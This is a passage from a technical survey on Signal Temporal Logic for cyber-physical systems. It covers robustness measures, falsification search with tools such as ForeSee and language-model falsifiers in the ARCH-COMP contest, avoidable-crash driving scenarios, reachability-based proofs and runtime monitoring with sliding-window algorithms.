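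The guarantee also covers only the moments for which there are values. Donzé and Maler (2010), who adapted robustness to STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, join the samples with straight lines. In the recording above, this puts the gap at 20.14 metres at about second 1.71 and again three seconds later, and at less than that in between. The robustness is then only 0.14 metres, which is much closer to violation than the once-a-second samples showed. Over a window with no samples, G holds automatically and its robustness is plus infinity.

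Donzé and Maler also treat predicates differently, writing each one as an expression that must be at least zero and using the expression's value as its robustness. "Gap − 20 ≥ 0" and "2 × gap − 40 ≥ 0" mean the same, but the second has twice the robustness. Their version of the theorem therefore limits changes in the expression's value, and an engineer has to work out the corresponding limit for the sensor readings. Rewriting a predicate this way does not change the signed distance that Fainekos and Pappas use.

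Robustness can understate the true margin. Suppose a car may drive in either of two adjacent lanes, and the formula is G (in left lane or in right lane). A car on the line between them is at the edge of both, so both predicates and the formula have a robustness of zero. But the car could move a whole lane width either way without breaking the rule. Fainekos and Pappas therefore call the computed number an estimate. They proved that it is exact for runs that satisfy a formula built only from "and" and G, and for runs that violate a formula built only from "or" and F, provided that "not" applies only to single predicates. In all other cases, the true margin is at least as large as the estimate.

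### Margins in time

A car can have a robustness of +1 metre even if it met its deadline with no time to spare. Donzé and Maler illustrate the problem with three signals that must be positive at some point in an interval. One is positive for much of the interval, one has a brief spike, and one becomes positive just before the interval ends. All three reach the same peak, so they have the same robustness, although a slight delay would make the last one fail.

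They therefore define time robustness, which replaces each predicate's distance with a duration. One version looks back and measures how long the predicate has had its current truth value. Another looks ahead and measures how long it will keep that value. Both are positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false, and the usual minima and maxima combine them. If the backward-looking result for a formula is two seconds, delaying the moments at which predicates change by less than two seconds cannot alter the verdict. The forward-looking result gives the same protection against changes that come early. (The names are confusing. Donzé and Maler call the backward-looking version "left", but *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) calls it "right", because it protects against shifts to the right.)

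In the gap example, the deadline for the drop at second 2 is second 5. "Gap ≥ 20" has only just become true at that sample, so the backward-looking margin is zero, and a recovery one second later would violate the formula. Donzé and Maler also combine distance and time by asking how large the time margin would be under a stricter or looser threshold. If 18 metres were enough, the gap would be too small only at second 3 and would recover at second 4, two seconds before its deadline, so the time margin would rise from zero to two seconds.

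In *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic*, Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues (2026) measure the margin directly for logs that record events instead of continuous signals. For a deadline, the margin is the deadline minus the time of the response. For a window, it is the time between the response and the nearer end of the window. In their example, a response must come between 10 and 20 time units after a request at time 5, so between times 15 and 25. Responses at times 16, 20 and 22 all satisfy the rule, with margins of 1, 5 and 3. The simulated heart described earlier has to respond between 180 and 240 milliseconds, so its response after 210 milliseconds has the largest possible margin, 30 milliseconds.

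Silvetti and colleagues proved that this margin changes by at most the sum of all the changes to the timestamps. A margin of 5 therefore has to cover the clock errors for the request and the response together. If the request actually came 3 units earlier than recorded and the response 3 units later, the delay is 6 units longer and the run breaks the rule.

A time margin protects against different timing errors depending on which shifts it allows. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) considers shifting all signals by the same amount or each signal by its own amount. The gap rule has only one signal, so both kinds of shift move the whole dip without changing its length. Neither would reveal that a slower reaction, which lengthens the dip, breaks the rule.

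### Hidden moments, mixed units and yes-or-no signals

Because G and "and" keep only the smallest value, a run's robustness can depend on a single bad moment. In the gap example, every gap after second 5 could double without changing the robustness. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, describe a car that must leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. One planned path returns to the lane afterwards and another doesn't, but both stray equally far at their worst moment, so the rule "always stay in the lane" gives them the same robustness. Time robustness has a similar weakness. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) points out that if a run fails one subtask, the minimum may not reflect that it completed another.

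Formulas with several kinds of signal also compare numbers in different units. Suppose a surgical robot must keep its force at or below 10 newtons and stay at least 5 millimetres from a nerve. At a force of 8 newtons and a distance of 5.5 millimetres, the margins are 2 and 0.5, so the distance determines the robustness. If an engineer records the distance in micrometres, its margin becomes 500, and the force determines the robustness instead. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.2 for the force and 0.1 for the distance, whatever the units. But this assumes that equal fractions of the two limits matter equally, which is a medical judgement. Scaling the margins by positive factors never changes the sign of the robustness, so the verdict on whether the robot meets the requirement stays correct even if the scaling compares force and distance poorly.

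Signals that are only true or false have no natural distance, so one convention assigns them plus or minus infinity. This works well for the rule G[0,30] (not puncturing → force ≤ 10), where "puncturing" only determines whether the force limit applies, and outside the puncture the robustness depends only on the force. Using +1 and −1 instead would distort the result. A force of 14 outside the puncture would score −1 instead of −4, because the robustness of an implication is the larger of two numbers, here −1 from the negated premise and −4 from the force limit.

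An infinite robustness value is less helpful for F[0,40] (stopped and in region). If the needle never stops, the robustness is minus infinity, whether the needle almost stopped inside the region or never slowed down. A program that uses robustness to search for violations or to improve a movement then has no indication of which direction to try. Replacing "stopped" with a limit on speed solves this if the speed is available.

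### Other ways to score a run

Averaging takes every moment into account, but a plain average can give the wrong verdict. If a run meets a limit by 3 at one moment and misses it by 1 at another, the average is +1, although the run has violated the limit. All the measures that Halder and colleagues compare avoid this error, since a score of zero or more guarantees that the run satisfies the formula, but some of them can give a negative score to a run that satisfies it. Averages can also make a severe violation look milder. When one requirement fails by 100 and another holds by 0.1, one of these measures returns −50.

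Smooth measures help optimisation programs that work by following slopes. An ordinary minimum or maximum depends on a single value and can switch abruptly from one moment to another. A common smooth substitute for the maximum of r₁ to rₙ is

(1/k) ln(e^(k·r₁) + … + e^(k·rₙ)),

where a larger k gives a closer approximation. Suppose the gap is 19.9 metres at all four samples in a three-second window. The true maximum is −0.1, so the car has not recovered in time. With k = 1, the formula gives +1.29, which has the wrong sign. With k = 20 it gives −0.03, which has the right sign, but a larger k also brings back the abrupt switches that the smoothing was meant to remove.

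Weighted measures let an engineer give some requirements more influence than others. Halder and colleagues object that suitable weights vary with the traffic situation and are easy to misinterpret, so they prefer to rank the requirements. In the broken-down-vehicle example, the planner compares paths first by collisions, then by progress and only then by lane-keeping, so it never has to weigh one unit against another. But strict ranking can let a trivial difference decide. A path with a violation score of 3.005 on the most important rule beats one with 3.006, even if their scores on the next rule are 100 and 2. Halder and colleagues therefore group violations into ranges and treat those in the same range as equal, although this sometimes selects a different path than exact ranking would.

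Halder and colleagues also combine the size and duration of a violation within each predicate to separate the two paths around the broken-down vehicle. They keep the ordinary minimum and maximum for everything else, so the sign of the result still shows whether the behaviour violates the requirement. An engineer has to choose how to weigh duration against size, and the result is no longer a distance in metres.

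Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, score a predicate by how likely it is to keep its current truth value. For each moment, their program generates 1,000 possible movements of the ego vehicle over the next 1.5 seconds. It calculates the share of these movements in which the predicate keeps its current value, then rescales that share to between 0 and 1 and adds a minus sign if the predicate is currently false. For "in the same lane as the other car", the lowest and highest shares in their data were about 0.19 and 0.99. If the predicate is true now and stays true in 70% of the movements, its score is (0.70 − 0.19) / (0.99 − 0.19), or about 0.63. This method gives yes-or-no predicates graded scores and puts all predicates on the same scale.

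Generating so many movements is slow, so Lin and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate the score from the current traffic situation. The model took less than 5 milliseconds per predicate on average on recorded motorway traffic. The sign remains reliable because the program checks the predicate directly and sets any estimate with the wrong sign to zero. Lin and colleagues also report that a planner using these scores followed traffic rules more robustly than the human drivers in the recordings.

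The score depends on the predicted movements, so a different choice of movements would give a different score for the same situation. Lin and colleagues drew the vehicle's final speeds evenly from a range of 17.25 metres per second either side of its current speed, and kept only physically possible movements. Real drivers rarely change speed that much in 1.5 seconds. A score of 0.63 also does not guarantee any distance in metres.

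### Harm and probability

Robustness does not measure how much harm a run could cause. If the gap at second 3 of the example were 2 metres instead of 17, the robustness would still be +1, because F uses only the best moment in each window. Even a gap of zero, a collision, would leave it unchanged. The formula sets a deadline for recovery but no minimum gap before then, so an engineer who wants one has to add it, for example as G[0,10] (gap ≥ 10). The formula also leaves out speed, although losing one metre of gap matters more on a motorway than in a car park. A surgical robot that exceeds its force limit by one newton scores −1 whether it bruises the tissue or tears it.

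Robustness does not measure the probability of an accident either. Donzé and Maler note that probabilities apply to a set of behaviours, whereas robustness describes a single one. Suppose two cars each complete a test with a robustness of +1 metre, but the first car's margin varies by 0.2 metres from drive to drive and the second's by 3 metres. The second car is far more likely to break the rule next time. Estimating that probability requires many runs or a model of how the behaviour varies. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* defines risk for a random process instead of a single recording, and Tumova and colleagues describe versions of STL that include probabilities or limits on risk in the formula. Such estimates are only as accurate as the assumed distribution, including how often other drivers cut in and how hard they brake.

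## Searching for violations in simulation and proving their absence

Falsification searches automatically for a simulated run that violates a formula, and it needs to find only one. A proof has to cover every run the model allows, and so far this has been possible only for fairly simple models.

### The falsification loop

A standard test model simulates a car with an automatic transmission. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use it to show how a program looks for a run that violates

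G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120).

The search repeats these steps:

1. The program chooses a throttle position (from 0 to 100) at seven evenly spaced moments of a 50-second drive, and a brake setting (from 0 to 325) at three. It fills in the values between these control points, so ten numbers determine the whole drive.
2. The simulator computes the car's speed over time.
3. A monitor computes the robustness, which here is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.
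4. If the robustness is negative, the search stops. Otherwise, an optimizer uses the results so far to choose ten new numbers, and the program returns to step 2.

In one drive, the throttle is at 100 for the first three control points and at 0 for the rest, and the brake stays off. The car reaches 119.6 at second 20, so the robustness is 0.4. The third control point is at second 16.7 and the fourth at second 25, so the throttle is already falling during the last few seconds that the formula covers. With full throttle at all seven points, the car reaches 120.2, so the robustness is −0.2 and the program has found a counterexample, an input that makes the system violate its formula. Anyone with the same model can check the result by running it with those ten numbers.

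Two toolboxes, Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011), made this loop widely available. Five of the eight tools in the 2026 falsification contest build on one of these toolboxes or use one to compute robustness.

### Why searches get stuck

An optimizer that only moves to nearby, less safe runs can get stuck at one whose neighbours are all safer, even though violations exist elsewhere. Simulated annealing, one of the oldest remedies, sometimes accepts a safer run to escape such a point. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that address other difficulties.

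| Difficulty | Remedy | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| One simulation takes hours | Search a fast approximate model, check each hit on the real one, and refit the approximation if the hit was false | ARIsTEO |
| One signal's margin hides another's | Choose which part of the formula to work on | ForeSee |
| The robustness gives too little guidance | Add a score that an engineer writes for the particular model | ATheNA |
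| The score arrives only at the end of a run | Reward a learning program at each step for behaviour that contributes to a violation | CRLFal |
| One model has many requirements | Search for all the violations together | Ψ-TaLiRo |
| The same, with simulations to reuse | Learn a simplified state machine once and check every formula on it | FalCAuN |

A second transmission requirement shows how one signal can hide another:

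G[0,30] (rpm < 3000) → G[0,8] (speed < 50).

The car violates the requirement if it keeps its engine speed below 3000 and still reaches a speed of 50 within eight seconds. Suppose the engine peaks at 3400 and the car at 40, which gives margins of 400 and 10. The robustness of an implication is the larger margin, here 400. Driving faster doesn't change it, so the optimizer gets no information about the car's speed until the engine's excess falls below 10. ForeSee avoids comparing the two margins by picking one part of the formula at a time and trying different choices to see which lead towards a violation.

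Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model that predicts robustness from the inputs, then simulates the inputs that look most likely to reveal a violation. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, point out that such methods usually assume robustness varies smoothly, which may not hold for complex formulas. Other programs use techniques from robot path planning to build a run piece by piece, branching whenever they inject a disturbance. This reduces simulation time, but is better suited to rules that forbid something. If a robot must complete a task, an unfinished run doesn't yet violate the rule, so the program cannot identify which branch is failing.

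Most of these tools also assume that they can set the inputs freely, which is reasonable for a throttle but not for a camera, whose images depend on where the car has driven. Elimelech and colleagues therefore search over environments, such as the positions of obstacles, and the simulator produces the images. After each small change to the environment, their program recomputes only the part of the run that the change affects. On a car whose neural network had to avoid obstacles, this method outperformed the alternatives they tried.

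### Competition results

ARCH-COMP, a yearly contest for verification tools, has a falsification category. Each tool gets ten attempts per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The models include the transmission, a line of five cars, a fighter jet's ground collision avoidance system, a neural network that levitates a magnet, and a pacemaker.

The table combines results from the 2026 contest with those of two other tools, FReaK and LLM-Falsifier. FReaK did not enter in 2026, but it was the best tool of the 2025 contest on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list. They developed LLM-Falsifier, which replaces the optimizer with a language model. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts out of ten, followed in brackets by the mean number of simulations those successful attempts used.

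| Requirement | Random inputs | ForeSee | CRLFal | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| After a shift into first gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 1 (923) | 10 (34) | 10 (41) | 10 (8.7) | 0 |
| The same for fourth gear | 3 (932) | 10 (40) | 10 (23) | 10 (2.4) | 0 |
| With the engine below 3000, speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 (251) | 10 (252) | 10 (53) | 10 (6.2) | 10 (4.7) |
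| The last two of five cars stay within 40 of each other | 10 (10) | 10 (39) | 10 (5.1) | 10 (3.6) | 10 (1.0) |

Guided search makes the biggest difference for the first requirement. Even full throttle exceeds the limit by only 0.2, so almost all random drives are too slow to violate it. But random inputs needed fewer simulations than ForeSee on the last requirement, and about as many on the second-to-last. A team that tests a new search method only on easy requirements could therefore credit its guidance for violations that random inputs would also have found.

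The columns are not strictly comparable. CRLFal worked with inputs that change only at fixed times, while the others could use smoother signals. CRLFal and LLM-Falsifier also stopped after 100 simulations, so they had less chance to succeed. The means leave out failed attempts, so a tool that succeeds once by luck can have a low mean.

Some entries also rely on human knowledge that the simulation counts don't show. For ATheNA, engineers studied each model and wrote a score for each requirement. For the 120 limit, the score rewards high throttle in the first 17 seconds and little braking. ATheNA still found no violation in any of its ten attempts, perhaps because, as in the example above, the throttle in the last three seconds decides the outcome.

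The organisers rerun the submitted inputs with an independent checker, which has exposed errors that the success rates did not show. FalCAuN samples signals only at intervals, and some of the violations it reported disappeared when the checker examined the signals between samples. In another case, the file format rounded throttle values just below the permitted limit of 61.2 up to exactly 61.2, and the checker rejected them.

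### Explaining where the violations are

An engineer can't tell from one counterexample which other inputs would fail. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, address this with FlexiFal, which learns a decision tree from simulated runs. The tree predicts robustness from a series of conditions on the inputs. For example, it might predict robustness below zero when the throttle is above 80 in the first five seconds and the brake is below 10. FlexiFal then simulates random inputs that meet those conditions. If none of them violates the formula, it adds the new runs to its data and learns a new tree.

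The tree found violations in 33 of 37 test problems. FlexiFal's other method, which searches a neural network trained to imitate the system, found them in 14. These totals understate how well this method works, because it cannot handle formulas with more complicated timing, which 13 of the problems had. It succeeded in 14 of the other 24, including the 120 speed limit, where the tree failed. Training the network for the transmission took four hours, which Kundu and colleagues did not count because engineers can reuse the network for other requirements.

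FlexiFal generally needs more simulations than competing methods, and its users chose the number of starting simulations for each problem by trial and error. Its advantage is that, after finding one violation, it can find more with little extra simulation. For the fighter jet, the tree method found one violation after 400 simulations and 513 seconds, and 50 after 500 simulations and 650 seconds. Having 50 violations helps an engineer see what they have in common and check that a repair covers more than one of them.

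### Language models as falsifiers

An ordinary optimizer receives ten numbered inputs and a score. LLM-Falsifier also gives the language model the formula, the signal names, the speeds during earlier runs, and the moment that determined the robustness. Given only numbers and scores, a small model needed an average of 25.2 simulations on the 120 limit and failed in one of ten attempts. With the formula and the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed", it needed an average of 1.4 and never failed.

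A larger model ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties. On six of them, it found a violation with its first input in every attempt. A purely numerical method can do this only by chance, since it has no information before the first simulation.

The results were much worse where the names didn't help. For the gear requirements, the robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 for many different inputs, so it didn't show whether the model's inputs were getting closer to a violation. On the levitating magnet, the results varied with the requirement. The model's first input violated a requirement on the magnet's path in every attempt, while random inputs never violated it. But for the requirement that the magnet settle near each new target position, the model found a violation in one attempt out of ten, while random inputs found one every time, after about 39 simulations.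 The model never found a violation on a steam condenser, where FReaK needed 45 simulations.

Each proposal from the larger model took about 82 seconds. Kundu and colleagues ran about 50 simulations of the transmission in roughly 16 seconds on their own computer, so one proposal takes about as long as 250 simulations. A language model saves time only if the simulator is slow, as simulators with realistic camera images often are. The language models in these tests date from 2025, so current ones may need fewer attempts. Another tool of this kind, GLLMPro, used GPT-5 in the 2026 contest. It requests up to eight candidates at a time and discards duplicates and invalid inputs before simulating the rest.

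### Crashes that the car could have avoided

A search for collisions in simulated traffic easily finds crashes that no driving software could prevent, and these reveal nothing about the software being tested. For example, if the search program controls the other cars, it can make one swerve into the ego vehicle from the side.

Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, filtered out such cases with responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of rules about safe distances and how a driver must respond when those distances are not kept. They simulated ten-second drives on a three-lane motorway with the ego vehicle and two other cars, and checked each drive against the RSS rules, written in STL, and a simpler rule against coming too close.

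| How the program chose the drives | Drives | Broke the simple rule | Broke RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 594 (59%) | 229 (23%) |
| Search guided by the simple rule | 1,000 | 980 (98%) | 594 (59%) |
| Search guided by RSS | 350 | 300 (86%) | 58 (17%) |

In 384 of the random drives, the cars came too close although the ego vehicle followed RSS. Hekmatnejad and colleagues discard these drives as uninformative. In 19 others, the ego vehicle broke RSS without breaking the simple rule. A collision test would have passed these 19 drives even though the ego vehicle drove dangerously. The monitor also reports which part of the rules failed by the largest amount, which was the limit on sideways acceleration in 67 of the 229 random violations.

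Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that the search guided by RSS produced a smaller share of RSS violations than random sampling, and a far smaller share than the search guided by the simple rule. These counts don't support Hekmatnejad and colleagues' recommendation to use an optimizer when finding a violation is the priority. One possible reason is that distance changes gradually and gives the optimizer a direction, while the RSS formula combines many triggers and limits. For this simulator, the better strategy was to search with the simple rule and filter the results with RSS.

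Two details limit how far these results apply to real cars. The RSS settings assume that the car in front brakes at no more than 2.5 metres per second squared, far less than in an emergency stop, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues chose their values for demonstration. The simple rule as printed joins its conditions for the two other cars with "and", so a drive breaks it only if both cars are too close at the same moment, whereas a rule that either car could trigger would need "or".

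### Scenarios with an attacker and a defender

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, make avoidability part of the scenario itself. Their program starts from realistic traffic and changes it as little as possible until it satisfies an STL specification. For a car that brakes suddenly in front of the ego vehicle, the central part is, slightly simplified,

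F[0.8,2] G[0,1] (lead acceleration < −3.5) and F[2.4,5] (separation < 0).

The car in front must brake hard for one second, and the ego vehicle would hit that car if it didn't react. Further clauses require the ego vehicle to stay clear of the car and on the road when it reacts 0.6 seconds after the braking becomes visible.

An optimizer that works on all the clauses at once satisfies the ego vehicle's safety clauses by moving the attacking car away, which cancels the attack. Zeng and colleagues therefore assign each clause to one vehicle, the only one whose movement that clause may change. The program first plans the attack against an ego vehicle that doesn't react, then holds the attack fixed and plans the ego vehicle's response.

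On 400 test cases with cut-ins and sudden braking, this method produced a valid scenario in 71% of attempts. Independent programs counted a scenario as valid if the attack took place and the ego vehicle could avoid it. The best competing method, a weighted sum of goals tuned separately for each type of scenario, reached 57%. When the clauses had no owners, the first method's rate fell to 1%.

Zeng and colleagues wrote the specifications for those 400 cases themselves. In a separate experiment, six language models drafted specifications from short descriptions of common crash types, and 152 of 698 attempts (22%) gave a valid scenario. When the models wrote program code for the optimizer instead, 100 of 698 attempts (14%) did. But the comparison the researchers had chosen in advance showed a difference of only four percentage points, which could be chance. An automatic check rejected 111 of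 the first drafts, for example because the ego vehicle responded to an attack before it could see the attack. Those drafts led to 3 valid scenarios without corrections and 15 with them.

Many of the remaining failures came from drafts that no movement could satisfy. A typical one required a car to turn across a junction while staying on the ego vehicle's road. One language model's drafts eventually produced valid scenarios for 11 of 16 crash types, but for four of those 11, only one attempt succeeded.

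The scenarios exposed weaknesses in two learned driving programs. In scenarios based on one set of recorded city traffic, the programs failed in 6% and 17% of cases, compared with 0% and 2% on the same traffic without the attack. Nearly all the additional failures were collisions with the attacking car in which the ego vehicle was at fault. The researchers could also make the test harder by adding a severity setting to the specification. With this setting at 4 metres per second squared, one program failed in 57% of the sudden-braking scenarios from a second traffic collection, up from 14%. The braking needed to avoid a collision was usually gentler than the setting, with a median of 2 metres per second squared in the city traffic.

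### From the simulator to a test track

All the driving results so far come from simulators. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) also tested a real self-driving car. They searched a simulator for dangerous situations with a crossing pedestrian, then recreated some of the safe and unsafe cases on a test track. On the track, 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe.

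More than a third of the simulated failures therefore did not recur on the track, so an engineer should investigate a simulated violation before treating it as a defect. About one in 15 tests that looked safe in simulation were unsafe on the track, which is a rarer but more dangerous error. Track tests are slow and expensive, so such rates usually come from few runs. The two percentages match fractions as small as 5 of 8 and 14 of 15, and one different outcome among eight tests would change the first by more than 12 percentage points.

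The agreement also depends on which tests the researchers select. A run that passes in simulation with a robustness of 0.1 metres can easily fail on the track if the pedestrian dummy starts a moment late or the car is slightly out of position. A run that passes by five metres should still pass despite such differences. Choosing mainly runs with robustness near zero would lower the agreement, even with the same simulator and car.

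### When a search finds nothing

For each of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list, at least one tool in the 2025 contest found a violation in all ten attempts. When another tool found none, its search had therefore missed a violation that existed. On a new system, an engineer whose tool finds no violation doesn't know whether the search missed one or none exists. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that falsification is good at finding bugs but gives weaker assurance than a proof.

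A search that finds no violation rules out violations only in the runs that the program simulated, and those runs can include only inputs that the program can express. If the program can change the throttle only every five seconds, it cannot find a failure that requires the driver to press the pedal twice in one second.

Random sampling can put an upper bound on the probability p that a random input violates the formula. The chance of seeing no violation in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is below 5% if p is greater than about 3/N. After N runs without a violation, an engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/N.

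In the contest, ten attempts to break the speed limit of 120 by random sampling used 1,500 simulations each, and all 15,000 runs stayed below the limit. By this calculation, fewer than one random drive in 5,000 breaks the limit. That is probably true, but a driver can break it by keeping the accelerator fully pressed. The calculation applies only to the distribution the program draws its inputs from, and real drivers press the accelerator fully far more often than happens in random inputs. Estimating the rate in real traffic requires inputs drawn from real traffic. Showing this way that fewer than one drive in a million has a violation takes about three million drives without one.

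The same calculation doesn't work for runs that an optimizer has chosen, because each choice depends on the earlier results. Part-X, a method available in Ψ-TaLiRo, combines guided search with a statistical estimate of how likely it is that violations remain. It divides the possible inputs into regions, predicts the robustness in each from the simulated runs, and keeps dividing the regions where the prediction is uncertain. Part-X allows sudden jumps in robustness between regions, but it assumes that robustness varies continuously within small neighbourhoods. If a violation occupies a tiny region that differs sharply from its surroundings, the estimate can be too low.

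### Computing every behaviour at once

Reachability analysis computes sets of states instead of simulating individual runs. It begins with all permitted starting conditions, computes a set that contains every state the system could be in a short time later, and repeats this for each following step. If every state in these sets satisfies "gap ≥ 20", then so does every possible run, including those that nobody has simulated.

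The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so programs use simpler sets that are slightly too large, called over-approximations. Suppose the ego vehicle starts 28 to 32 metres behind another car. Once a second, it adjusts its speed so that over the next second it closes a quarter of the gap beyond 20 metres. It closes 2 metres if the gap is 28 metres and 3 metres if the gap is 32. The gap shrinks ever more slowly and never falls below 20 metres.

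A crude program stores only the range of gaps and the range of closing speeds, not which speeds go with which gaps. The smallest gap it computes after one second is therefore 28 − 3 = 25 metres, even though no car at 28 metres closes at 3 metres per second.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True range of gaps (m) | 28–32 | 26–29 | 24.5–26.8 | 23.4–25.1 | 22.5–23.8 |
| Computed range (m) | 28–32 | 25–30 | 22.5–28.8 | 20.3–28.1 | 18.3–28.0 |

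Up to second 3, the computed range proves that the gap stays at 20 metres or more. At second 4, the range includes values below 20, such as 18.3 metres, so the result is inconclusive. A real run might reach 18.3 metres, or that value might appear only because the program overestimates the range. The result would be a definite violation only if the whole range were below 20.

In this example, the proof succeeds if the program splits the starting range and treats 28–30 and 30–32 metres separately, since its lowest values at second 4 are then 20.4 and 21.0. However, splitting soon takes too much computation for larger systems. The contest's fighter jet has 16 continuous variables, and halving the range of each gives 65,536 combinations. Better programs delay this problem, but don't remove it, by using shapes that preserve the connection between variables such as gap and speed.

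The "eventually" operator causes a further difficulty. Suppose one possible run has a safe gap only during the first second after a cut-in, and another only during the third. Both satisfy F[0,3] (gap ≥ 25). But at every moment the set contains at least one unsafe gap, so a program that checks one moment at a time cannot confirm the formula. A verifier must keep track of which states belong to the same run, or split the set so that all the runs in each part have a safe gap at the same moment.

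### How far proofs reach

Elimelech and colleagues note that no algorithm can solve the reachability problem in general, and that the method remains limited to systems that are relatively simple or specially restricted. Neural networks make the problem harder because they combine thousands or millions of parameters in a strongly non-linear way. Researchers have analysed networks whose structure they know and can exploit, or which have few inputs. A network that steers by camera has an input for every pixel, and nobody has an exact description of all the images a road could produce.

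Recent work on STL has mainly made the analysis more automatic. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) covers systems with linear equations. Its program automatically refines the sets it computes until it can prove or disprove the formula, so the user doesn't have to guess a suitable step size. *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Lercher and Althoff, 2024) covers systems that switch between different equations, such as a car changing gear. A verdict may be unknown because the set is too large to decide the formula or because the program hasn't computed far enough ahead, and this method distinguishes the two cases. The program checks the formula while it computes the sets and stops as soon as the verdict is certain.

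The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) for the ARCH contest's non-linear systems category lists five participating tools: Ariadne, CORA, DynIbex, JuliaReach and KeYmaera X. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, which uses logical rules to prove safety from the system's equations.

Falsification tools can also use reachability analysis. FReaK learns a linear approximation of the system from simulations, computes the approximation's reachable sets and selects the input predicted to have the lowest robustness. It then runs this input in the real simulator, so an inaccurate approximation can waste a simulation but cannot produce a false violation. FReaK can therefore use reachability analysis on systems that are too complicated for a proof.

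The methods differ most in what an engineer has to know about the system beforehand.

| Method | What it assumes | What success means | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | A simulator that can run chosen inputs | The model violates the formula in this run | Whether the real machine does too |
| Random sampling | The same, and a realistic distribution of inputs | Violations are rarer than a stated rate, with a stated confidence | Rare violations |
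| Part-X | A simulator, and robustness that is locally continuous | An estimate of where violations are and how likely they are to remain | Small regions that differ sharply from their surroundings |
| Reachability analysis | Equations for the system, with limits on every uncertain quantity | Every run of the model satisfies the formula | Behaviour outside the equations or limits |

A proof depends more on its model than a counterexample does. If a simulator uses the wrong tyre friction, a counterexample may be false, but one track test can show whether it is real. If a proof assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared, it does not cover a car that brakes at 8, and no single track test can confirm that the limit always holds. Engineers can reduce this risk by monitoring whether the proof's assumptions hold on the road. The perception system and most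 of the driving software are too large for such a proof, so falsification and track tests remain the practical choice for them.

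## Checking requirements while the machine is running

A monitor that runs alongside a machine in service can catch problems that earlier tests and proofs missed, if it reports them early enough for a response. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe one such use, called runtime assurance. An unproven component controls the machine, and when the monitor detects a problem, a fallback takes over and brings the machine to a safe state. The monitor must process each sample before the next one arrives, and the small computers inside vehicles and robots cannot store data from the whole run.

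### A short memory for each subformula

A live monitor evaluates a formula from the inside out, just as it would be evaluated on a stored trace, but for each subformula it keeps only the values that may affect later verdicts. For a predicate, the current value is enough. For an operator with an interval, the monitor must compute the smallest or largest value in a window that moves forward with time.

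Searching the whole window at every sample would be slow because a ten-second window at 1,000 samples per second contains about 10,000 values. Bartocci and colleagues describe a faster algorithm by Daniel Lemire. To find the largest value in the window, the monitor discards a stored value as soon as a larger one arrives, because the newer value will also stay in the window longer. The table applies this algorithm to O[0,3] (gap ≥ 20), which means "the gap was at least 20 metres at some point in the last three seconds", using the ten-second recording from the robustness example.

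| Second | New value of gap − 20 | Values kept | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 6, 3 | 6 |
| 2 | −1 | 6, 3, −1 | 6 |
| 3 | −3 | 6, 3, −1, −3 | 6 |
| 4 | −2 | 3, −1, −2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At second 4, the 6 is too old for the window, and the −2 replaces the −3. At second 5, the 3 is too old, and the 1 replaces everything else. Each value enters the list once and leaves it once, so the average work per sample doesn't grow with the length of the window. If the values fall steadily, the list grows to hold every sample in the window.

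Past operators without a time limit need even less memory. For "the force has always been at most 10", the monitor stores only the lowest margin so far. For "φ since ψ", it takes the smaller of φ's current value and the previous result, then the larger of that and ψ's current value. Future operators without a time limit are harder to monitor. One method in the survey by Bartocci and colleagues treats the parts of the formula with bounded intervals as predicates and builds an automaton for the rest. The automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the formula's length.

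### Turning deadlines into questions about the past

A deadline refers to the future, but a monitor has only past samples. RTAMT, the monitoring library by Yamaguchi and colleagues, therefore rewrites every formula with bounded future intervals as a formula about the past and evaluates it one horizon later. Instead of asking at the moment of a cut-in whether the gap will be safe within three seconds, it asks three seconds later whether the gap has been safe:

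O[3,3] cut-in → O[0,3] (gap ≥ 25)

If the gap must also stay safe for five seconds, the horizon is eight seconds and the formula becomes

O[8,8] cut-in → O[0,3] H[0,5] (gap ≥ 25).

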